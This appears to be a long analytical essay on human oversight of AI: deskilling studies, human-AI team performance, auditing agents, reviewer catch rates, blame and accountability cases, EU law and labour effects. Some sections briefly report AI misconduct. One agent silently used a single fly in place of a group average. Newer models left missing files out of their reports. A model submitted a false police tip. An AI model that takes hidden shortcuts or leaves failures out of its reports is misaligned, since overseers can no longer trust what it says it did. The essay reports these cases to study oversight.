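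The trial could have missed a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The Polish estimate was a 31 per cent fall, but it covered adenomas of any size. A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in unaided detection, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025. That study covered a single hospital, and its team included developers of the AI system.

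Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after the AI is removed. They cite research showing that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear could search less thoroughly on days without the AI, while still knowing how to search. This would be a change of habit rather than the fading of skill that Bainbridge described.

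The evidence that experienced doctors lose their skills within months is weak. The studies do not test Bainbridge's main worry, which was about people who stop doing the work altogether or never learned to do it without the machine. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

### When the AI does better alone

A checker with all these weaknesses could still be worth having if the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to test this. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually consider a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

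On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent, more than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one cannot judge when the AI is wrong.

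The average has not improved with newer AI, although earlier results suggested it might. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

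*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Companies that put a human in the loop usually use the same arrangement, and as AI improves, it will reduce accuracy at more and more tasks. But the experiments mostly measured average performance on short tasks, where a trivial error may count as much as a deadly one. A checker who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they can recognise and prevent a rare disaster.

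### Overseeing agents

There is more to check in an agent's work than in a diagnosis, because an agent takes many steps and any of them can be wrong. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They distinguish between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent while it runs, and steering it beforehand with instructions and limits.

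The clearest example concerns auditing. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. It returned a tidy file with numbers inside the team's margin of error, but when the researchers checked its steps, they found it had used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent them all. With a different batch of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer in an equally tidy file.

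Checking every step of an AI system's work can take longer than doing the task by hand. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. When asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from east to west, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, and a person with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably answer the question sooner.

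To monitor a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looks at a graph of the front legs. The left and right legs should alternate, so Ryo can spot a mistake at a glance if they don't. Ryo also described a smaller mistake that the graph would not reveal. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code will still run without errors.

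Steering an agent also takes effort. An agent given a short prompt has to choose its own method and may choose badly, but writing a detailed prompt requires the scientist to work out much of the method first. In one small experiment, the detailed prompt gave slightly better results but made the agent more expensive to run.

This fieldwork is good evidence of how an agent's errors can escape notice, but it comes from one laboratory and cannot show how common such errors are or how often reviewers miss them. The team reviewed the agents' runs afterwards, not live, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about monitoring.

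Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, and they produce more text than anyone can follow. Users who no longer do the underlying work also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without thinking.

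The paper has no data of its own, and the research it cites supports some of these steps better than others. Experiments have repeatedly found that people rely too much on AI advice. Research has also found developers taking shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, among others, as evidence for the loss of skill, but the Norwegian results make that study weaker support than it first seemed. The training loop is a hypothesis, and they describe it as "potential". To test the thesis itself, researchers would have to spend months following people who oversee agents and measure whether they get worse at it.

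### Errors that nobody reports

A checker often starts from the agent's own account of what it did, which may leave out the most important part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. So a model can behave better overall and still be harder to check, because a reviewer who doesn't know a file was missing has no reason to ask what the agent used instead. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

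Sometimes nobody checks a machine's work for a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic was using its own model, so it was in a far better position to notice than most companies that use agents.

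### Fewer errors and worse checking

As AI systems improve, checkers may catch a smaller share of the errors, even though fewer errors get through overall. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a person checks them all and catches 60 per cent of the errors, missing 40. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the checker, who now rarely finds any, catches just 30 per cent and misses 7.

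| | 100 errors, 60 per cent caught | 10 errors, 30 per cent caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 3 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 7 |
| Checks per error caught | 167 | 3,333 |
| Correct outputs rejected, if the checker wrongly rejects 2 per cent | 198 | 200 |

The customers are better off, with 7 errors reaching them instead of 40. Even if the checker had stopped looking, only 10 would have got through. But if each check takes two minutes, finding an error now takes 111 hours of work, up from about five and a half.

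The customers could lose this benefit in two ways. A company with a more reliable AI will probably use it more, and at about 57,000 outputs the number of missed errors would be back to 40. The remaining errors could also be more harmful. If each did six times as much harm as an old one, the total harm would be slightly greater than before.

The table's last row helps to explain why adding a person can make a good AI worse. Nearly one in four of the checker's objections is right with the older version, but only about one in 68 is right with the newer one. If the checker sends rejected work back for another look, the false alarms only waste time. But a checker who replaces the rejected answers would turn 200 right answers into wrong ones while fixing three mistakes.

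These numbers are illustrative, and a real catch rate might fall by more than half or by less. Most companies do not know their own catch rate.

### What might help

Planting known errors is one way to measure how many a checker catches. Airport security systems add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, and researchers have studied how well the results measure each screener's performance. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output, and giving reviewers a break or retraining if they miss too many. Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. If planting 90 errors in the example brought the catch rate back to 60 per cent, the checker would miss four real errors instead of seven.

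Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one as soon as they have made their decision, should reduce that problem. A larger difficulty is that a few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. The real errors may also be of a kind that nobody thought to plant, as with the planted software faults discussed earlier.

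Another remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that supports this approach. It found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, though participants tended to dislike the designs that worked. Recording an answer first also requires people to do the whole task, which removes most of the labour saving expected from the AI. The approach makes sense for a hospital that wants a second opinion, but not for one that has dismissed nine tenths of its radiologists. It also doesn't stop people from giving good advice too little weight once they see it.

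Regular practice without AI should preserve skills, and Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. There is little evidence that this works for AI-assisted work. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did 648 colonoscopies without AI in three months, or about 34 each. If it fell because they had got used to waiting for the AI, practice might need to include feedback on what they missed. The obvious test would be to compare doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who had none, but the colonoscopy studies did not include this comparison.

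The most promising remedy is to give the person and the AI separate jobs. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol for radiology. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist could interpret it first and leave the report to the AI. Alternatively, the hospital could divide the cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. The proposal has no results yet, and Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes.

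Research on other divisions of labour is encouraging. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In their 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. They caution that the finding is exploratory and that something else about those experiments may explain it.

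The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with almost 106,000 women. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, an AI system scored the risk, and generally one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas on some images, so its role was not completely separate from the radiologists'. Sánchez reports that radiologists in the AI arm found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard arm, with 44 per cent less reading. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more frequent in the AI arm, although they would have been if its radiologists had been missing more dangerous tumours. The AI helped to decide where radiologists should look most carefully, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

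## Who is blamed when a supervised machine fails

A person who misses a machine's mistake may be held responsible for it, even if most people in the same position would have missed it too. Some critics go further and argue that companies keep a human reviewer mainly to have somebody to blame. Writers often treat two terms common in this argument as synonyms, although they describe different things.

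### Accountability sinks and moral crumple zones

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, developed the idea of the accountability sink in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, he defines it as a mechanism that produces a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner". Even two people can create one. *Accountability Sinks*, an essay on the blog 250bpm, describes a couple who stop quarrelling about the dishes by taking alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn.

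Davies set out to condemn such arrangements but changed his mind after about a year of writing. A modern economy is too complicated to run on personal decisions, and most people would rather have a judge who follows the written law than one who follows his own prejudices. He objects to accountability sinks that break the feedback between the people a decision affects and the people who could change it. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes his proposed rule that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

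*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example in the paper is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and said less about the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had started to replace. Under the certification rules, the autopilot was working correctly as long as it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so by those rules only the pilots could be at fault.

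An accountability sink, as Davies defines it, protects the people who made a decision and may leave nobody to blame. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is the person who gets the blame. Both can occur together if managers escape blame because it has fallen on an operator. When Doctorow calls a worker an accountability sink, he means something closer to Elish's term than to Davies's definition.

Elish says a moral crumple zone can arise by accident, and does not think every automated system has one. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. She notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

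### The charge against human review

The critics argue that it is fair to blame people for an error only if they had a real chance to notice and prevent it. Some reviewers have no such chance but are blamed anyway, so the critics conclude that the purpose of the review is to place blame.

The principle needs some qualification, because the law often makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving. But this kind of liability usually falls on whoever runs the activity and can insure against it, and it doesn't imply that they behaved badly. A reviewer may also have been able to prevent an error before the review began. Someone who agrees to sign 500 reports a day knows beforehand that they will not be able to read them all. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what would have happened to them if they had refused.

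The rest of the argument depends on facts, which differ a great deal from case to case.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her and did not predict in time that she would cross the car's path. The car was a modified Volvo, and its built-in safety features were disabled by Uber while Uber's software was driving. Elish reports that those features would probably have stopped the car before it hit her.

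Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for having inadequate safety procedures, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency people develop when they monitor automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one.

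Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was indicted for negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had the means, the time and full authority to brake, so she deserves some of the blame. But her job was to sit alone for hours watching a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at such work. She also had no say in the decisions to remove the second staff member and disable the car's automatic brakes. Under Davies's rule, Uber's managers should have answered for those decisions. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

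### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed the summer reading guide that Doctorow uses as an example. Ten of the 15 books on the list did not exist. The freelancer who wrote it admitted using AI without checking the results and said the fault was entirely his. King Features, the Hearst unit that produced the supplement, stopped working with him and said he had broken its policy against using AI to create content.

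Doctorow blames the writer's workload. He compares it with that of the journalist Jason Koebler, who once worked on similar lists at the *Washington Monthly*. Koebler was one of three interns on each list. An experienced journalist was in charge of them, and a fact-checking department supported their work.

Doctorow is probably right about the supplement as a whole but not about the list. The writer had time to catch the errors in the list, since looking up 15 titles takes perhaps a quarter of an hour and he could have dropped any book he failed to find. Checking all 64 pages at an hour each would have taken eight working days, which he may not have had.

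The newspapers' part fits Davies's definition well. Neither paper's editors checked the supplement, because it came from an outside supplier, and the supplier relied on the freelancer. Apparently nobody at either paper had decided that the list was fit to print. The ban on AI also helped the supplier, which could present the error as one man's breach of the rules without explaining why one man had written so much of the supplement.

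### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

Lawyers sometimes cite court cases that chatbots invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI made up, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month.

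Only some of the 2,184 entries involve a lawyer who was punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases, about one in five. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. The number of lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully, and nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed.

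Most of these lawyers had a real chance to prevent the error. Checking whether a case exists takes minutes, and a lawyer can decline to sign a document or ask the court for more time. Several courts also made clear that the lawyer's later conduct affected the penalty. In a Colorado case from 2023, a lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern. He served 90 days of suspension.

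Courts seem to consider how much chance a person had to catch the errors. In the database's entries for late April 2026, people without lawyers mostly received warnings and none paid a fine, while several lawyers paid between $1,000 and $17,200. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the document at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

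Employers and software companies can also contribute to these errors. Some lawyers were using research products built for their profession. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a study published in 2025 found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent in these products, though newer versions may do better. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of them, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted company supplies the tool. A firm that buys such a tool and then raises everyone's caseload shares responsibility for any invented citations that follow, although the lawyer's name will be on the document.

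A second person can sign a document without checking it. In May 2026 Georgia's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin's entry on the case lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having relied on invented or misrepresented cases. Each may have assumed that the other had read the cases.

### Doctors who signed denials in seconds

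In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare each claim with a list of tests and procedures it would pay for with a given diagnosis. The software passed the mismatches to a doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials at once.

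Cigna said that the report was misleading, that the software was simple sorting technology rather than AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. The reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care at the time, but patients could be left with the bill. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action against Cigna to go ahead.

The doctors had formal authority, since only they could issue the denials, but nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Some may have been able to slow down and open a patient's file, at some risk to their standing with their employer. Yet the lawsuit is against the company, as was most of the public criticism. Many states require a doctor's judgement before an insurer can refuse a claim on medical grounds, and the signatures seem to have served to suggest that a doctor had exercised it. This is close to a pure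 accountability sink, because every denial carried a doctor's name but it is doubtful that any doctor had decided it.

### Whether review exists to place blame

The critics are right that some reviewers have no real chance to catch errors, and that people lower down can take blame that belongs higher up. But in these four cases, the two problems coincide less often than the critics' argument requires. The insurance doctors had the least time to check and largely escaped blame. The lawyers were heavily blamed, but most of them could have prevented the error in minutes. The safety driver and the freelancer are the best examples of moral crumple zones, but both were partly at fault.

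Four famous cases are a poor sample. A reviewer who loses a job after missing an error that nobody could have caught is unlikely to make the news. The research on missed errors gives good reason to think such people exist, but it doesn't show how many there are.

The conclusion about purpose is harder to support. A reviewer may take the blame even though the company expected the review to work, and managers who have never measured a reviewer's catch rate can easily believe it is high. A company's response to learning that the rate is low is better evidence of its motives. If managers know that reviewers have only a second or two for each case and change nothing, they are keeping the review for some reason other than catching errors. That reason may be to place blame, but as with Cigna, it may also be to satisfy a legal requirement.

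### What the law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although awareness does not remove the bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

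Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to the uses listed above from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

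These duties fall on the companies that make and use the systems, rather than on the individual overseer. This makes sense under Davies's rule, since the companies control the design and the staffing. But Article 14 does not say how long a review should take, and it would probably not have applied to any of the four cases, even if they had happened in the EU with the rules in force. Cars come under separate vehicle legislation, and the high-risk list does not cover a freelancer's chatbot or a lawyer's research tool. The list covers the pricing of health insurance but does not clearly extend to a private insurer's decisions about claims.

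Professional duties apply much more widely, and they fall on individuals. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, whatever tool produced the draft. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and managers at law firms must set clear policies on AI. The federal rule also makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, except in unusual circumstances, so a court can pursue the people who set the workload.

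### The power to refuse a signature

Liability also gives professionals power. If a bridge cannot go ahead without an engineer's signature, and the engineer could lose a licence by signing carelessly, the engineer has a strong case for demanding enough time to check the drawings, and the employer can't easily dismiss the demand as laziness or fussiness. The risk also helps to justify higher pay and makes a refusal to sign more credible.

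Under American rules, an aircraft's pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" its operation. Elish cites this rule to show that pilots kept the responsibility as automation took over more of the control. But the rule also gives pilots the authority to refuse to take off in bad weather, regardless of the airline's schedule.

The court decisions against lawyers could have a similar effect. A junior lawyer whose boss wants a document filed in ten minutes can now point to hundreds of cases in which someone got into trouble for not checking. Without those cases, a careful lawyer would just look slower than everyone else.

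Still, Cigna's doctors had only 1.2 seconds per claim, even though their signatures were required. A required signature gives a worker bargaining power only if signing without reading carries a real risk and the employer cannot easily find someone else to sign. A licensed profession that disciplines careless members can meet both conditions, but a freelancer competing with hundreds of others meets neither and still takes the blame. This does not settle whether such legal duties will preserve jobs as AI improves.

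### What would make the responsibility fair

A reviewer needs enough time, and this is the easiest condition to verify. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 in an eight-hour day. An employer who assigns 96 has decided that two thirds of them will not be done properly, and should answer for the resulting errors, whoever signs for the work. Most review software can record how long each case was open, so after a failure investigators should be able to tell whether the reviewer was careless or the schedule was impossible.

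The reviewer also needs the right information. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in the system. According to Elish, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work can be in the same position if the agent's report leaves out a missing file or a failed step. At a minimum, the reviewer should be able to see what the agent actually did and what kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

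Someone with authority to stop the machine also needs some influence over what happens next. Although Vasquez could brake, she had no way to put a second person in the car. A reviewer who finds the same error every week should be able to report it to someone who can fix the system or withdraw it. This would restore the feedback that Davies thinks bad accountability sinks destroy, and make the review useful for more than catching errors one at a time.

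None of this helps much if reviewers can lose their jobs for using the authority. When a reviewer stops a system, managers will tend to notice the delay but not the accident that may have been prevented. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people from dismissal for overriding a platform's automated decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such protection, though an employer could write it into a contract. That protection would have to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary, because reviewers who are safe only when proved right will hesitate in doubtful cases, where a second look is most useful.

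## Who gains and who loses: employers' motives, pay and workload

Managers decide how many people check an AI system's output and how long each of them gets. Doctorow offers an economic explanation for why they allow too few people and too little time. It runs through his December 2025 lecture and the book that followed, and it has four premises:

- Investors can recover what they have put into AI only if it replaces large numbers of well-paid workers.
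- AI cannot do those workers' jobs.
- AI companies will persuade employers to dismiss the workers anyway.
- The workers who remain will spend their time checking the AI's output and taking the blame for its errors.

The argument doesn't depend on all four being equally strong. If AI could do the jobs, employers would have more reason to dismiss people, though they might need fewer people to check its work afterwards.

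### Whether AI has to replace people to pay

Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) describes a calculation that Doctorow attributes to investment banks. The United States has 32,000 radiologists earning an average of $360,000 a year, or about $11.5 billion altogether. If employers would pay AI companies 80 per cent of that for the same work, radiology would be worth $9.2 billion a year to those companies. The same calculation for every occupation gives $16 trillion. Doctorow grants that AI can help some workers, but says that nobody able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it wants that.

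Investment in AI is large, and ICWA's *Who serves whom?* puts the American private total at roughly $286 billion in 2025 alone. But employers also buy AI to get more work done. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programmer costs $200,000 a year and that $20,000 of AI raises the value of the programmer's output by 20 per cent. The employer gains $20,000 after paying for the AI, without dismissing anyone. Ten million such purchases would bring AI companies $200 billion a year. GitHub used AI to get more work done when it rewrote its Copilot software, a project that Toub says the company could not have afforded before agents existed.

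This works only where somebody wants the extra output. A hospital can't usefully read more X-rays than its patients need, so once its radiologists are faster, the obvious way to save money is to employ fewer of them. Doctorow's premise is too strong for the whole economy but reasonable for work like radiology, where demand is limited.

### What AI can and cannot do

Doctorow's case against AI's abilities rests on how language models work. In *Textured*, Doctorow (2026) calls their imitation of human writing remarkable, but argues that statistical extrapolation without a theory of the world has "hard limits". In a programming example from Doctorow's lecture, the standard code for reading web pages is called lib.html.text.parsing and the code for Word files is lib.docx.text.parsing, but somebody named the PDF version lib.text.pdf.parsing. A model that follows the pattern will write code that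 uses lib.pdf.text.parsing, which does not exist. Criminals can predict this mistake and publish malicious code under the missing name.

The danger is real, but the example suits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent runs its code, and if the library is missing, it gets an error message and tries something else. The criminals' version would load without an error, so companies still need a list of approved libraries, which a computer can enforce. Doctorow also says that an AI's bugs are statistically indistinguishable from working code, but tests and compilers find them by how they behave, even if they look the same on the page. Agents rewrote Bun in over a million lines of code, and by July its creator knew of 19 faults they had introduced, so the claim that AI cannot do skilled programming is no longer credible.

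Doctorow's argument is stronger when applied to whole jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that a radiologist also consults patients, works with other doctors and manages staff. But an employer can cut jobs without an AI that can do a whole job. If an AI does half the work of ten people, and the remaining tasks are easy to regroup, five people can do them.

Doctorow's evidence that AI projects fail is weaker than it looks. The book, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, cites a 2025 MIT report in which 95 per cent of commercial deployments had no measurable effect on profits. The report relied on interviews, a small survey and public announcements, and it appeared before the current agents. A useful tool can also take more than a few months to affect profits. *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026) relies on Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant who claims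 "0% success in a year and a half" among the corporate AI projects he has seen. His account draws on his consulting work and hundreds of anonymous conversations. Companies whose software projects are going well have less reason to call him, and he blames many failures on poor management and missing documentation, which would cause other software projects to fail too.

### Cutting staff before the AI is ready

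Suresh is more useful on why employers might act on false beliefs. An executive who admits that an AI project failed embarrasses colleagues who have announced successes, and may lose the job to someone more enthusiastic. Executives might all prefer to be honest together, but none wants to go first. In one company he describes, a division rebuilt its software for AI agents, found that ten people had used it, and then started another agent project.

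Some employers have cut jobs too soon. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot had made 45 customer service jobs unnecessary. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing and managers were answering phones. In August the bank admitted its mistake and reversed the cuts. The payments company Klarna also began hiring people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive said cost-cutting had lowered quality, but its total staff kept shrinking. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) says other businesses have rehired workers too, but gives no numbers.

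It is harder to tell how common this is. American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, less than 5 per cent. If executives exaggerate what AI does for them, as Suresh believes, they may also blame it for cuts they would have made anyway. The half a million technology workers Doctorow mentions lost their jobs over about three years. Those layoffs began just after a hiring boom, before AI agents could do much programming.

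*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll data and found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This does not fit Doctorow's expectation that employers will target senior programmers, who are expensive and inclined to argue. AI may not be the only cause of the fall, since interest rates and earlier overhiring also affected technology companies.

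Among the workers who remain, checking has become a larger part of many office jobs without taking them over. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 people who used AI at work, respondents said they spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it. In a Danish survey of 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024, about 8 per cent said chatbots had created new tasks for them. Both surveys mostly concern chatbots, and current agents produce much more to check.

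### Which tasks the machine takes

Pay for the workers who stay depends on which tasks are left for them to do. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two clerical jobs that computers transformed. Between 1980 and 2018, the typical pay of American accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Over the same period, the typical pay of inventory clerks fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

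In their model, Autor and Thompson assume that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they need, and that someone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones. They also assume that each worker must do all the tasks in a job that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task determines who qualifies. When software took over filing and simple arithmetic, accounting clerks were left with the puzzling discrepancies, which fewer people can resolve. Inventory clerks were left with counting and stacking, which most people can do, after software took over their pricing and record-keeping.

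Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, measuring the expertise in each task by how specialised the words in its official description were. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18 per cent rise in pay, and occupations that became more expert tended to employ fewer people. Independently of expertise, occupations that lost tasks also tended to shrink. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses needed only a limited amount of accounting.

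The model predicts higher pay for a senior programmer who reviews agents' work. AI writes the routine code and leaves the programmer the design and the risky changes, which few people can judge. Junior programmers lose the task that made them valuable. Autor and Thompson expect junior programmers' pay to fall, but think their numbers could grow as people without deep technical skills enter the field. The payroll figures for young workers do not show that growth. A senior engineer who can instruct an agent may not need a junior programmer.

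A subtitle translator who corrects a machine's draft is the opposite case. The machine does the difficult part, and someone with a weaker command of the original language can tidy up awkward sentences, so more people can do the job and it pays less. But catching a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning still takes someone who could have translated the original. A checker's pay therefore depends on whether the buyer notices the errors that only an expert would find and will pay to avoid them.

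Automation can lower the skill a job requires and later raise it. Software first took over much of the thinking in Amazon's warehouse work. Now that robots are taking over the physical tasks, Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

### What happened to translators

Translators became checkers of machine output earlier than most professionals. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that many agencies stopped paying freelancers to translate subtitles from scratch. Instead, they pay them a lower rate to correct a machine translation, which is called post-editing. According to a summary of the article in AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work, cutting demand for humans*, one large agency cut its rate from about $5 per minute of video to $1.50, and the per-word rates of a translator of legal and academic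 texts fell by about half.

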